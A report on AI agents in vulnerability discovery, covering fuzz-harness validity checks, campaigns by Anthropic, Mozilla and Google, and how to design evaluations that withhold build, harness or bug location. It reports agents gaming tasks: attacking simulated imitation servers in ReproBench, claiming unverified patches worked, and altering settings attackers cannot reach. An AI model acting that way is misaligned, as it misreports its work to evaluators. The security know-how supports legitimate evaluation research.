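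Real cases can be much harder to recognise. Lyu and colleagues describe a harness for the video library libaom that used one byte of fuzzer input to select between two image formats, I420 and I444. I444 needs much more memory for colour, but the harness always allocated only enough for I420. When the input selected I444, the encoder read past the end of a buffer, six library functions below the harness in the call stack. The harness had called a public function with arguments of the right types, and the rule it broke was in a description of image formats, not in any of those six functions. PromeFuzz, which generated the harness, classified the crash as a library bug.

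### Four principles and how QuartetFuzz checks them

The group behind FuzzingBrain has tried to catch such faults before fuzzing starts. Its paper, *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (Sheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026), sets out four conditions for a valid harness and introduces QuartetFuzz, a system that writes and checks harnesses. In the table, API means the set of functions a library offers to other programs, and a call graph shows which functions call which.

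| Principle | Requirement | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| Logic correctness | The harness has no bugs of its own, such as leaks or data left over from the previous input | Run it under sanitizers on inputs chosen to expose such bugs |
| API protocol compliance | It calls functions in a valid order with valid arguments, handles errors and frees what it creates | Watch the calls in a debugger and run inputs chosen to break the rules |
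| Security boundary respect | A harness that properly uses only public functions could cause the same crash | Search the call graph for a public function that leads to the target code |
| Entry point adequacy | The chosen function leads to the target code and to risky memory operations | Search the call graph and compute a danger score |

Under the paper's definition of logic correctness, if the library calls made for each input run cleanly when repeated alone in a fresh process, the harness must also run cleanly on all the inputs in sequence. A correct harness would therefore fail this test if the library wrongly kept data from one image to the next.

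The danger score of a function *f* is a sum over the functions *g* that it can reach within 20 calls:

danger(f) = Σ unsafe(g) / d(f, g)

Here unsafe(g) counts the unsafe operations in *g*, such as memory copies, and d(f, g) is the number of calls between *f* and *g*. A function that is two calls away from six unsafe operations and three calls away from three more would score 6/2 + 3/3 = 4. An adequate entry point needs a score above zero, and QuartetFuzz also uses the scores to rank its candidates.

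QuartetFuzz avoids the palette fault by starting from a public function where it can, so the library's own checks run first. If no public function leads to the code, it starts from an internal one, and a crash there is weaker evidence of a vulnerability.

One agent first collects the rules for each function from header files, tests and existing callers, citing a file and line for each. Another agent writes the harness, compiles it and then tries to break it. It picks the rules that its code seems most likely to violate and writes an input to test each one. The debugger shows whether an input reached the function, and the sanitizers show whether it caused a fault. Of the 16 detailed checks for logic and API protocol, 12 run the harness in this way, and the other four analyse the code without running it. A harness that passes then runs for ten minutes before the agent may submit it.

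### Faults in existing and generated harnesses

Sheng and colleagues first applied the logic and protocol checks to 586 harnesses in use at OSS-Fuzz, from 70 projects. They skipped the entry-point checks because a library's own developers may have good reasons to call an internal function. The system reported 53 faults in 28 projects. Maintainers have confirmed 45 of these, about 8 percent of the harnesses, and fixed 35. The team withdrew one further report after a maintainer objected. The true share of faulty harnesses may be higher, because the system dropped any suspected fault that it couldn't repair without losing coverage.

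One harness, for the text library HarfBuzz, read the bytes of a pointer instead of the fuzzer's input. A one-character change fixed it and raised coverage 29-fold. Fourteen of the 35 repaired harnesses had been producing false crashes. Two other harnesses had been hiding real bugs. One called OpenSSL's functions in the wrong order, and correcting it exposed an out-of-bounds read that had been in the DES encryption code for more than 25 years.

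The team then had QuartetFuzz write 115 harnesses for 23 projects. The harnesses produced 81 crashes. The system attributed 37 to the library and 44, more than half, to faulty harnesses, even though an agent had researched the rules before writing the harnesses. Better sample inputs on four of the projects exposed five more bugs, bringing the total to 42 reports. Maintainers fixed or confirmed 29 reports, rejected two and had not yet judged 11.

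The paper gives a false-positive rate of 4.8 percent (two out of 42), which counts the 11 open reports as correct. Among the 31 reports that have been answered, the rate is 6.5 percent. One of the confirmed bugs appears to be the overflow in the `_safe` conversion function that FuzzingBrain V2 also reported, so the two systems' totals overlap.

For its ablations, the team used 100 functions that already had a sound harness in OSS-Fuzz, and hid that harness from the agent. OSS-Fuzz-Gen wrote working harnesses for 64 of the functions and PromeFuzz for 74.

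| Version of QuartetFuzz | Working harnesses out of 100 | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96 | $1.65 |
| Without the inputs meant to break the harness | 84 | $1.04 |
| Without the research into API rules | 83 | $1.35 |
| Without the call graph | 88 | $1.14 |
| With Gemini 3.1 Flash writing the harnesses | 89 | $1.64 |

Given the principles as a written checklist, the best of five models produced only 79 working harnesses, even after repeated attempts to fix build errors.

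However, a harness counted as working in these tests if it compiled and ran some of the library's code. Without the hostile inputs, 12 more harnesses failed, all of which compiled but never reached their target, so that check clearly helps harnesses reach their targets. The ablations don't show how many false crashes any part of the system prevents. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no fully deterministic checker for the four principles, which is why they measured coverage instead.

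### Other ways to check a crash

| Check | What it catches | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | A harness that never reaches the target | Misuse of the library can reach the target too |
| Replay through the ordinary program | Any crash that depends on the harness | It rejects real bugs in functions the program never calls |
| Comparison with real callers | Impossible arguments and missing set-up | Callers in other software may behave differently |
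| Review by a second model | Misuse that shows in the code or in values at run time | Unwritten rules, and wrong explanations that sound plausible |
| Maintainer confirmation | Unwritten rules and intended behaviour | Many reports get no answer, and some answers reflect policy |

Coverage has to be measured at the target itself. A harness for the graphics library cairo created an ordinary image and called two functions on it that are meant only for PDF output. This put the image into an error state, so the drawing function returned early every time. The harness still covered plenty of other code, so its total coverage would not have revealed the problem.

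Replay through a program such as swatch2png gives the strongest evidence when it works. Of the 21 bugs that FuzzAgent found in libaom, seven can be reached directly through the library's own command-line tools. A tester who required such a replay could have rejected the other 14, although a program that calls libaom differently might still trigger them.

*FalseCrashReducer* (Amusuo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used agents to reduce false crashes from OSS-Fuzz-Gen, partly by comparing a crash with the function's real callers. On 1,500 functions, it reduced spurious crashes by up to 8 percent and cut reported crashes by more than half. The shorter list saves work, but it is an improvement only if few of the discarded crashes were real.

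A second model's verdict depends greatly on the information it has. PromeFuzz's reviewer had the trace and summaries of the library's functions. Lyu and colleagues checked the 316 distinct crashes it had accepted as library bugs and found that 315 were harness errors. In 239 of those, the reviewer lacked facts about the program's run-time state, such as the chosen format in the libaom case. FuzzAgent's reviewer can stop the program in a debugger, read those values and look up the rules that apply to them. It accepted 128 crashes, of which 102 were real bugs. This comparison comes from FuzzAgent's own developers, but the gap is too large for a few disputed verdicts to explain.

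A stronger model, GLM-5.2, rejected 14 of 20 false crashes that FuzzAgent's reviewer had accepted. The researchers did not report the same test on the real bugs, so some of the improvement could come from GLM-5.2 rejecting more crashes in general, including real bugs.

*CKGFuzzer* (2024) shows the same risk. Its reviewer attributed 168 of 199 crashes to misuse of the library, counting unclear cases as misuse. The researchers checked a tenth of the 168 by hand and agreed every time. But if one in ten of the rejected crashes had been a real bug, a random sample of 17 would have included none of them about one time in six. *Orion* (2025) also uses an agent to sort crashes, and the agent groups duplicates and reduces each crash to a small reproducer.

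Maintainers know things about their projects that reviewers can't look up. After FuzzAgent's team checked its crashes by hand, it dropped six more because of maintainers' replies. One was an out-of-memory crash in libvpx, which the maintainers considered expected because the video format allows pictures of 65,536 by 65,536 pixels. But maintainers have little time. When the QuartetFuzz team asked 50 projects to collaborate on AI-generated harnesses, 58 percent never replied and 10 percent refused. Their main concern was the number of false reports from earlier tools, so sending them every crash to judge would make the problem worse.

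### Whether a library should withstand any input

Someone who finds a crash through an improper harness may argue that the library should not have crashed anyway. This is right for the contents of a file. An attacker can put any bytes in an image, so libswatch should handle all of them without crashing.

The reply is much weaker for arguments that come from the calling program. In C, a function that receives a pointer and a length usually can't check that the memory is that long. If a harness passes a 100-byte buffer and gives its length as 5,000, no check inside `swatch_read` could reliably detect the error, so the resulting crash doesn't show a fault in libswatch.

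Some mistakes fall between these cases because a library could catch them but doesn't have to. *Prompt Fuzzing for Fuzz Driver Generation* (2023) reported 44 distinct crashes, of which the researchers judged 30 to be valid bugs and six to be false. They attributed the other eight to poor robustness in the libraries. Such a crash can occur when one call fails and returns a null pointer, which the harness then passes to the next call. The false-positive rate is 14 percent if those eight count as legitimate findings and 32 percent if they don't.

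If a harness crashes because it uses a call's result without checking for null, the crash is more serious when a real program makes the same mistake and an attacker's file can cause that call to fail. Without such a program, the finding is a suggestion for making the library more robust, and maintainers may reasonably decline it. They have less reason to blame the caller if the documentation doesn't say that the result must be checked.

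### The judgement that comes with a supplied harness

When a benchmark supplies the harness, its designers have already judged that a crash through it counts. FuzzingBrain-Bench, for example, accepts any reproducible fault as long as the program produces some output and the crash site is not in the harness. According to Sheng and colleagues, the fault may even be in another library that the project uses. The libaom crash would pass this test because it occurred inside the encoder. This rule works only because the benchmark's designers chose the harnesses and the agent can't change them.

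That judgement is occasionally wrong. The audit found false crashes from 14 harnesses that OSS-Fuzz was already running, so benchmarks built from OSS-Fuzz's results may also contain a few false crashes. CyberGym's before-and-after test gives it some protection against them, but FuzzingBrain-Bench has no such test.

An agent in FuzzingBrain-Bench can submit any crash it gets. Under the same rule, an agent that wrote its own harness could score by passing a false buffer length to every function in the library. It therefore has to show that its harness uses the library properly, and the evaluator has to decide which evidence to accept. Checking harnesses is a substantial part of the work. QuartetFuzz had to sort through 81 crashes to find 37 worth reporting.

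## What people still supplied in real bug-finding campaigns

Agents have found thousands of new bugs in widely used software without being given a description of any of them. These campaigns resemble a researcher's work much more closely than reproduction tasks do. But people did some of the preparation in every campaign, and most published accounts give little detail about it.

The table compares six searches. The CyberGym researchers ran agents on current versions of OSS-Fuzz projects. Anthropic regularly tests its own models on OSS-Fuzz projects, and it separately used Mythos Preview to search operating systems and browsers. Anthropic also scanned open-source projects itself under Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations with important software. Mozilla searched Firefox, and Google uses an agent called Big Sleep to check V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome.

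| Search | Who chose the project | Who built it | Who chose the code | Who wrote any harness | Who confirmed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym's runs on current code | Researchers, from OSS-Fuzz | People, through OSS-Fuzz | Agent, within reach of each supplied program | People, through OSS-Fuzz | Sanitizers, then the researchers |
| Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test | Anthropic, from OSS-Fuzz | Not stated | Agent, starting from a supplied entry point | Not stated | Severity grading; human review not stated |
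| Mythos Preview in operating systems and browsers | Anthropic | Not stated; the agent received a running copy | Model, through its file ratings | Not stated | AddressSanitizer, another agent, then contractors |
| Glasswing's open-source scan | Anthropic | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Security firms, Anthropic or maintainers |
| Mozilla's search of Firefox | Mozilla | Not stated; Mozilla had existing fuzzing infrastructure | Scaffold gave each agent a file; choice of files not stated | Not stated; agents wrote test cases | AddressSanitizer, then Mozilla's engineers |
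| Big Sleep on V8 | Google | Not stated | Google pointed the agent to new commits | Not stated; the agent wrote test cases | ClusterFuzz, then Chrome's developers |

Among the projects marked "not stated", an agent may have compiled some for the first time, but no account of the six searches reports it.

### Existing entry points in OSS-Fuzz

Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 on the latest versions of 431 projects under CyberGym's Level 0 rules. GPT-4.1 caused 16 crashes and GPT-5 caused 56. The researchers examined the crashes by hand and confirmed 7 new vulnerabilities from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-5. Four appeared in both sets, so the total was 25 distinct vulnerabilities.

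The published figure of 34 zero-days also includes nine that the researchers identified among the stray crashes from the reproduction runs. In those runs, the description of a different bug may have led the agent to the right part of the program. The nine bugs had been in the code for at least 969 days on average.

GPT-5 found one new vulnerability for about every 80 fuzzing programs it tried. Before the agents started, people had written all 1,748 of those programs and compiled each project for fuzzing.

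Anthropic's internal test is about four times as large. Carlini and colleagues write that the company runs its models on about 1,000 OSS-Fuzz repositories, trying each of about 7,000 entry points once. It grades the worst crash from each attempt from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (full control over what the program executes next). Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 in about 100 and tier 3 in one. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes at tiers 1 and 2, a handful at tiers 3 and 4, and reached tier 5 on ten fully patched programs.

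All three models had the same entry points, so Mythos Preview's lead mostly reflects a greater ability to find and trigger bugs reachable from them. Its 595 crashes amount to about 8.5 percent of the entry points. They are not 595 new vulnerabilities, because the repositories have about seven entry points each and several can lead to the same faulty function. Carlini and colleagues do not report the number of distinct bugs.

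### A running copy of the target

The searches of operating systems and browsers had no list of entry points. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and browser. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000. The team says the model found almost all of its bugs without help after the initial prompt.

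However, a lot of work came before that prompt, because each agent started with a running copy of the project. An ordinary container shares its host's kernel, so testing OpenBSD's kernel would also require a virtual machine or some substitute for the kernel. Carlini and colleagues do not describe how they set this up.

The researchers also chose to concentrate on memory errors, partly because AddressSanitizer can confirm them and partly because the team had long experience validating them. Without such guidance, an agent might spend much of its time on flaws that are hard to check.

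The person writing the prompt did not have to be a security expert, though. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and had a working attack the next morning. This is good evidence that the model can choose where to look, but weak evidence that it can compile the target, because the engineers may have used an environment that colleagues had already prepared.

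### The Glasswing counts

By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and collected 23,019 candidate vulnerabilities. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that the model produced, before anyone has checked it (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of these and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8 percent.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) gives the number of projects scanned as more than 1,000. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives it as 281, but Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, quotes the company as saying that 281 is the number of projects that had received reports.

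Applying the 90.8 percent rate to all 23,019 candidates, for a total of almost 21,000 real vulnerabilities, would be a mistake because the firms probably did not review a random sample. Echo, a software supply chain company, points out that the rate may mainly describe the best candidates.

Anthropic's disclosure dashboard also counts as "true positives" bugs that maintainers may decide not to fix, either because normal use rarely reaches the code or because the project does not try to defend against that kind of attack. The security firms confirm that the flaw exists, but only the maintainers can judge whether it matters to their project.

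The same problem affects severity ratings. Contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89 percent of the 198 reports that Carlini and colleagues describe. But in a later group of 27 published vulnerabilities covered by Help Net Security, the model's ratings differed from those of independent scorers and maintainers in 14 cases, and 13 of those ratings were too high. For example, the model rated a flaw in Temporal Server as critical, but the maintainers rated it low because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Source code often doesn't record how people deploy a program, so an agent that reads only the code can easily misjudge which inputs an attacker controls.

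Later updates show many more candidates but few additional fixes. The September and November figures come from two analyses by the security company VulnCheck, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). The October figures come from Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

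| Date in 2026 | Candidates | Reviewed by people | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,900 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | Not stated | 202 |
| October 8 | Over 29,000 | About 6,000 | Not stated |
| November 2 | 37,966 | Not stated | 217 |

Between September and November, the model added nearly 12,000 candidates while recorded fixes rose by 15. This gap doesn't show that most candidates are false, because maintainers need time to write patches and Anthropic thinks it misses some fixes that projects make without a public notice. But people cannot check candidates as fast as the model produces them. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawn findings, and questions how Anthropic accounts for these in its latest true-positive rate of 94.2 percent.

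To address the shortage of reviewers, Anthropic offers OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings straight to maintainers who sign up. In a trial reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026), penetration testers checked 97 serious findings. Of these, 85 met Anthropic's criteria for disclosure, 11 were real but duplicated other findings or known issues, and one was invalid.

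According to VulnCheck, curl's maintainers decided that 19 of 34 published reports did not describe vulnerabilities, although some of the 19 may still be ordinary bugs. OSS Scanner lets maintainers define part of the attack surface by specifying what to test and which inputs might come from an attacker.

CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that partner organisations in Glasswing found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, while Anthropic's own scan of open-source software found 5,500 between April and October. The partners could search software they already knew how to build, and they had ready access to the engineers who wrote it. That must have helped, but the partners may also have searched much more code, so the 23-to-one ratio does not show how much these advantages contributed.

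### Mozilla's tools and engineers

Mozilla describes its preparation in more detail than Anthropic does. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the developers first fixed a set of bugs Anthropic had sent them in February, then built their own scaffold on top of their existing fuzzing infrastructure.

The team started with Opus 4.6 and looked only for sandbox escapes, bugs that let code confined to one process gain control over a more privileged one. At first, engineers watched the agent in a terminal and adjusted its prompts. Once it worked well, they ran many agents in parallel, each in its own virtual machine with one target file. The rest of the system selected what to look for and where, removed duplicates and tracked fixes. That part was specific to Firefox, and the team revised it many times with the engineers who received the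 bug reports.

Mozilla does not say who compiled Firefox for the virtual machines. Its team had years of fuzzing experience and would have had working sanitizer builds, so the agents probably started from a working build. They could change the browser's source code when they needed to imitate an attacker who already controlled a sandboxed process, and the agent or the scaffold then had to recompile Firefox.

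The agents did write some of their own test code. To trigger one bug, an agent simulated a malicious DNS server by intercepting the function calls that Firefox uses to look up addresses. For another, it altered the colour picker so that a test could choose a colour without a person clicking. This code does much the same job as a fuzz harness. These cases are good evidence that an agent can write such code when the build and the test tools already work.

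They also carry some of the same risks as a badly written harness. In Help Net Security's *What Mozilla learned running an AI security bug hunting pipeline on Firefox* (2026), the Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead reports fewer than 15 false positives. In most of them, the agent had changed something an attacker could not, for example by switching on a testing preference or calling a private function. The team updated the scaffold each time to prevent similar mistakes. For memory errors, the scaffold included instructions for agents to keep working until they triggered AddressSanitizer.

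Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. According to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, earlier work with Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs in Firefox 148. Anthropic presents this as a more than tenfold increase from one model to the next. Mozilla attributes the improvement to both better models and much better techniques for directing them. People still had to deal with the results, and more than 100 contributed code to the fixes.

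### Reading V8 instead of fuzzing it

Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, compared Big Sleep, an agent that reads code, with Fuzzilli, a fuzzer. *Fuzzers vs. AI* (Groß, 2026) counts the bugs each reported in V8 from April to September 2026. Big Sleep runs once a day, and Google prompts it to review new commits and write a test case for any bug it finds. Fuzzilli runs continuously and usually starts testing new code within a few hours.

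Fuzzilli, a specialised tool for fuzzing JavaScript engines, was already well established when Fratric (2021) credited it with finding many bugs in them. It changes programs in its own intermediate language, which produces working JavaScript more easily than changing random bytes does.

| Reports from April to September 2026 | Big Sleep | Fuzzilli |
|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 441 | 316 |
| Bugs labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 |
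| Vulnerabilities with a fix, without duplicates or intended behaviour | 45 | 37 |

The leader changes at each step. Many of Big Sleep's early reports concerned configuration problems with little effect on security, and many of Fuzzilli's were probably duplicates with slightly different stack traces. Groß considers the last row the fairest comparison and calls it roughly a tie. He does not compare the cost per bug because Google has not tuned either system for cost.

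In the bug tracker, the overlap between the two systems' vulnerabilities was 25 percent. Groß thinks this method tends to underestimate the overlap. One likely reason is that developers may fix a bug that one system reports before the other can find it. In separate experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023, the estimated overlap was about 60 percent. On either estimate, each approach can find a substantial number of bugs that the other misses, and Groß recommends using both.

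The comparison shows that an agent can find many bugs without a conventional fuzz harness, even in a program that a specialised fuzzer tests constantly. V8 makes this fairly easy, however, because it runs JavaScript. A test case is a short program, so nobody has to write C code that turns bytes into function arguments. For a library function that no existing program calls, the agent would still have to write a caller, even if it never ran a fuzzer.

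Both systems also relied on tools that Google had built long before Big Sleep. They send their crashes to ClusterFuzz, which sorts them and files reports in Chrome's issue tracker. V8 already had a mature set-up for running the test cases. The new commits pointed Big Sleep to the code to examine, as the diffs do in AIxCC's delta-scan tasks.

For bugs that cause no crash, reading has a larger advantage over fuzzing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compares four ways of finding logic bugs, in which a program breaks a rule about how it should behave. The test used 21 known bugs from SQLite, image-png, zstd and Brotli, and an input counted if the old and fixed versions produced different results. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the scores for the model Mythos 5.

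| Method | Bugs found from source code alone | Bugs found when people also supplied the broken rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reviews the code | 11 | 20 |
| Model writes an informal correctness proof | 8 | 21 |
| Model helps a fuzzer | 0 | 1 |
| Model directs symbolic execution | 0 | 2 |

KLEE uses symbolic execution, which calculates inputs for different paths through a program. In the informed trial, the model identified 13 of the bugs while reading the source, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two of them.

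Telling the agent which rule the program broke nearly doubled its score for code review. A researcher looking for an unknown bug would not have that information, so the 11 bugs found without it are the better guide to unaided search. Even those 11 may include some remembered bugs, since several newer models could recall most of the bugs published through 2024 without seeing any code. But Mythos 5.2, which found 15 of the 21 from source code alone, also found five of the nine that no model could recall.

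### How much of the preparation the agents did

These campaigns suggest that agents already do some of the preparatory work themselves. Mythos Preview chose which files deserved the most attention. Cloudflare ran it on more than fifty of its own repositories and saw it write small programs to check suspected bugs, compile them and fix them when they failed. In CyberGym's reproduction runs, Wang and colleagues saw agents follow a project's own instructions to compile it and then test it directly.

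All of this arguably depended on work by experts. Cloudflare found that the model searched aimlessly when the prompt only asked for vulnerabilities in a repository. It did much better when it was given a function, a type of attack, an explanation of where untrusted data entered, and a document describing the system. Mozilla's scaffold incorporated knowledge from years of testing Firefox. CyberGym's agents started with harnesses, and the OpenBSD agents with a running system.

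The evidence favours the view that agents can choose which code to examine. When people gave Mythos Preview a whole project, it found the faulty files, which no reproduction task asks it to do. Agents could also often work without a fuzz harness, provided the target was a complete program or came with suitable test tools. The campaigns provide almost no evidence on whether agents can compile an unfamiliar project. The agents that compiled CyberGym projects were working with software that people had already built for OSS-Fuzz.

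The missing information matters much more for campaigns with many targets. If an engineer had spent a 40-hour week preparing OpenBSD, that would be less than two and a half minutes for each of the thousand runs. Anyone with a few important targets can spare that time. Glasswing's scan covered more than 1,000 projects. At five hours each, the average for one harness generator in the test by Lyu and colleagues, preparing them by hand would take about two and a half years of full-time work. Agents may have done that work for Anthropic. But OSS-Fuzz also supports more than 1,000 projects, so existing builds could have covered much of the scan, and Anthropic has not said which projects it took from OSS-Fuzz.

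## Designing a test that withholds the environment, the harness or the location

The campaigns above have no comparison case, so we can't tell from them how much of the preparation agents could do. An evaluator can create a comparison by giving the same agent the same bugs several times and removing different aids each time.

### Five versions of every task

The test starts with a set of known bugs, each with a working build, a harness that reaches the fault, a PoC and a fixed version. For libswatch, the five versions of the task would look like this:

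| Version | What the agent gets besides the source code | What the evaluator removes |
|---|---|---|
| Everything supplied | A sanitizer build with its scripts, all the project's harnesses, and a description that names the run decoder | Only the PoC and the fix |
| Without the build | The harnesses' source code and the description | Also the compiled programs, Dockerfile and OSS-Fuzz scripts |
| Without the harness | The library compiled with a sanitizer, and the description | Also every harness, both source code and compiled program |
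| Without the location | The build and all the harnesses | Also the description and any stack trace |
| Without all three | Nothing | All of the above |

Everything else should stay the same. In their decoy experiment, Zhang and colleagues paired each run that had decoys with one that didn't, and kept the prompt, tools, environment and limits the same. The model's reasoning setting also has to match. In *CyberBinGym*, Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents compiled vulnerable and fixed versions of programs without the source code. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 triggered the bug in 18 of 20 tasks with maximum reasoning, but in only 6 without reasoning.

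The aids overlap, so removing just one takes some care. A harness written for the run decoder practically gives away the location. The version without the location should therefore include all the project's harnesses, as the AIxCC final did, and so should the version with all the aids. An OSS-Fuzz build script often lists the harnesses by name, so the version without the harness needs a script that compiles only the library. Some projects also keep harnesses in their own repositories, and the evaluator has to delete those too.

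The project's history can reveal the fix. *VEX-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can judge if a known flaw is exploitable in a given program, supplies a single snapshot with no Git history. Removing the history also takes away a legitimate research tool. Claude, for example, found the Ghostscript bug by reading old commits. An evaluator could instead keep the history up to the vulnerable version and delete later commits.

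The evaluator should also rebuild every project and rerun every PoC shortly before the test. Lyu and colleagues cite a study in which 91,240 of 968,922 OSS-Fuzz builds, about 9 percent, failed. A broken build in the version with everything supplied would make the aids look less useful than they are.

### What single removals miss

Suppose an agent solves 80 percent of tasks with everything supplied, 72 percent without the build, 56 percent without the harness and 32 percent without the location. Subtracting the three losses from 80 predicts a score of zero with all three withheld, while multiplying 80 by the share kept in each case (0.9, 0.7 and 0.4), as in the chain formula, predicts about 20 percent. Only a run with all three withheld can show the true figure.

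The true figure could be below 20 percent if one aid can replace another. An agent that loses only the description or only the harness can still get a clue from the other, so each loss alone may do little harm, but an agent that loses both has no clue left. The figure could be above 20 percent if the losses overlap because the same projects are hard at every step, as in the earlier example of easy and hard projects.

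Ablations of bug-finding systems show how much the losses from removing different components can overlap. *ChainFuzzer* (2026) describes a fuzzer for AI agents that use several tools. Removing three of its components one at a time lost 302, 269 and 233 of its 365 findings. These losses add up to 804, more than twice the number of findings, which means many findings depended on more than one component. *Contextualizing Sink Knowledge for Java Vulnerability Discovery* (2026) combined language-model agents with a Java fuzzer and found seven vulnerabilities that neither had found alone, so pooling results from separate tests of the two would have missed all seven.

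A bug description probably adds less when the agent can find the changed code for itself. In CyberGym, the description more than doubled GPT-4.1's success rate. The agents tested by Wijayadi and colleagues could already compare the vulnerable program with the fixed one. On 50 tasks, adding a description raised the success rate of Moonshot's Kimi K3 from 64 to 70 percent but lowered Codex's from 90 to 86 percent. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and Codex had little room to improve.

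A complete design has eight versions because it also includes the three ways of removing two aids together. An evaluator who can afford only one of those three should remove the harness and the location, since they overlap most. With 100 tasks and three attempts at each, five versions require 1,500 runs and eight require 2,400. Codex averaged about $28 per run in the main CyberBinGym test. At that rate, five versions would cost about $42,000 and eight would cost about $67,000.

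### A budget for the extra work

An agent that has to compile the project has less time to look for the bug. If the limit is 90 minutes and the build takes 40, 50 minutes remain for the search. Using the same time limit for every version of the test shows how much the aid helps someone who has that much time. Allowing more time for the harder versions is better for finding out whether the agent can do the work at all.

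An evaluator can largely answer both questions by giving every version the same generous limit and recording when each success occurs. The evaluator can then estimate the success rate at any smaller limit, although an agent that knows its limit may pace itself differently.

Results from Shi and colleagues show that a single budget cut-off can mislead. In CyberGym-E2E's end-to-end setting, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 4.4 percent of tasks with a $1 budget, 14.5 percent with $5 and 20.7 percent with $10. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 10.4 percent with $5 and only 10.6 percent with $10. A larger budget might have helped GPT-5.2-Codex considerably, but probably not Claude Sonnet 4.5.

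Fuzzing time needs its own limit. *deepSURF* (2025), which presents a harness generator for Rust libraries, gave each version in its ablation 672 hours of processor time, split equally among the harnesses. Ten harnesses would get about 67 hours each, and 100 would get less than seven. If each harness got a fixed amount of time, an agent could gain computing time just by writing more harnesses.

The cost of each success is also worth reporting. When Wijayadi and colleagues withheld the fixed program, Codex triggered 11 bugs instead of 18 in 20 tasks, a 39 percent drop, while the average cost per task rose from $31.42 to $36.59. The cost per triggered bug therefore nearly doubled, from about $35 to $67.

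### Scoring a crash through the agent's own harness

The evaluator can't simply run the agent's crashing file through the original harness, because the agent's harness may interpret the same bytes differently. One harness for libswatch might treat the whole input as an image file, while another might take the width and height from the first few bytes and build the header itself.

A fairer test is to compile the agent's harness with the evaluator's clean copies of the vulnerable and fixed versions of the library, then run the file on both. The submission passes if only the vulnerable version crashes. Using clean copies ensures that the agent gets no credit for a fault it introduced into its own copy. Wijayadi and colleagues similarly kept their grading builds outside the agent's workspace.

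This test rejects most harnesses that misuse the library, because they crash both versions, but it can still pass a submission that should fail. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) points out that the patch recorded for a bug need not include every change between the vulnerable and fixed versions. An unrelated change could therefore stop the crash. The fix might also add a check that happens to catch the harness's mistake. A person should review the submissions that pass, using the validity checks described earlier, and compare the location of each crash with that of the known fault.

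A harness can also fail to compile against the fixed version because a function was renamed. The evaluator should adapt such a harness by hand before scoring it, since the failure is not evidence about the bug.

Comparisons between versions of the test should count only the intended bug. An agent given a description of the bug will look for it, while an agent without one may report whatever it finds first. If any crash counted, removing the description could raise the score.

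Under the stricter rule, an agent may get no credit because it stopped after finding a different but real bug. Shi and colleagues suggest asking the agent for as many bugs as it can find and giving credit if any of them is the intended one. The evaluator should use this instruction in all five versions and report the other confirmed bugs separately. This count would also include bugs that only the agent's own harness can reach, such as the overflow in the `_safe` conversion function.

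### Recording where a run failed

A final score can't distinguish an agent that never compiled the project from one that nearly triggered the bug. The evaluator should therefore save evidence from each stage:

| Stage | Evidence that the agent succeeded |
|---|---|
| Build | The library compiles in a fresh container, and the sanitizer reports an overflow added to a test copy |
| Choice of code | The agent's log shows that it selected the faulty function for closer study |
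| Harness | The harness passes the validity checks, and coverage shows that it runs the faulty function |
| Trigger | The agent's input crashes the vulnerable version |
| Intended bug | The same input leaves the fixed version running, and the crash matches the known fault |

*ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) withheld the environment and recorded six stages. It gave agents only the catalogue number of a known flaw in the firmware of an internet-connected device, such as a router. The agents had to find the right firmware, unpack it, identify the faulty program, run it on a different machine and trigger the flaw. An automatic scorer had to cite a file or log line for every point it awarded.

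The last two stages earned points only if the agent used the real program. This rule mattered because in 45.3 percent of the 450 runs the agent resorted to a simulated vulnerability, for example by writing a small imitation server and attacking that. Shi and colleagues likewise saw agents claim, without checking, that their patches worked.

ReproBench tested five models on 30 flaws, giving 150 model-flaw pairs, and counted the best of three attempts for each pair. In 11 pairs the agent scored close to full marks for getting the real program to run, and in eight of those it also triggered the flaw. Most failures therefore came before the last step, triggering the flaw.

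Eight out of 11 would be a poor estimate of how often agents can trigger a flaw, because those 11 were probably among the easiest. Six of the 16 successful runs involved one device whose processor type matched the test machine's, so the agent didn't need an emulator.

To measure a later stage fairly, the evaluator has to supply the results of the earlier stages for every task, including those where the agent failed to produce them. *AgentXploit* (2026) has a benchmark of 72 vulnerabilities in AI agent software, and one mode does this by giving the agent the description of each vulnerability.

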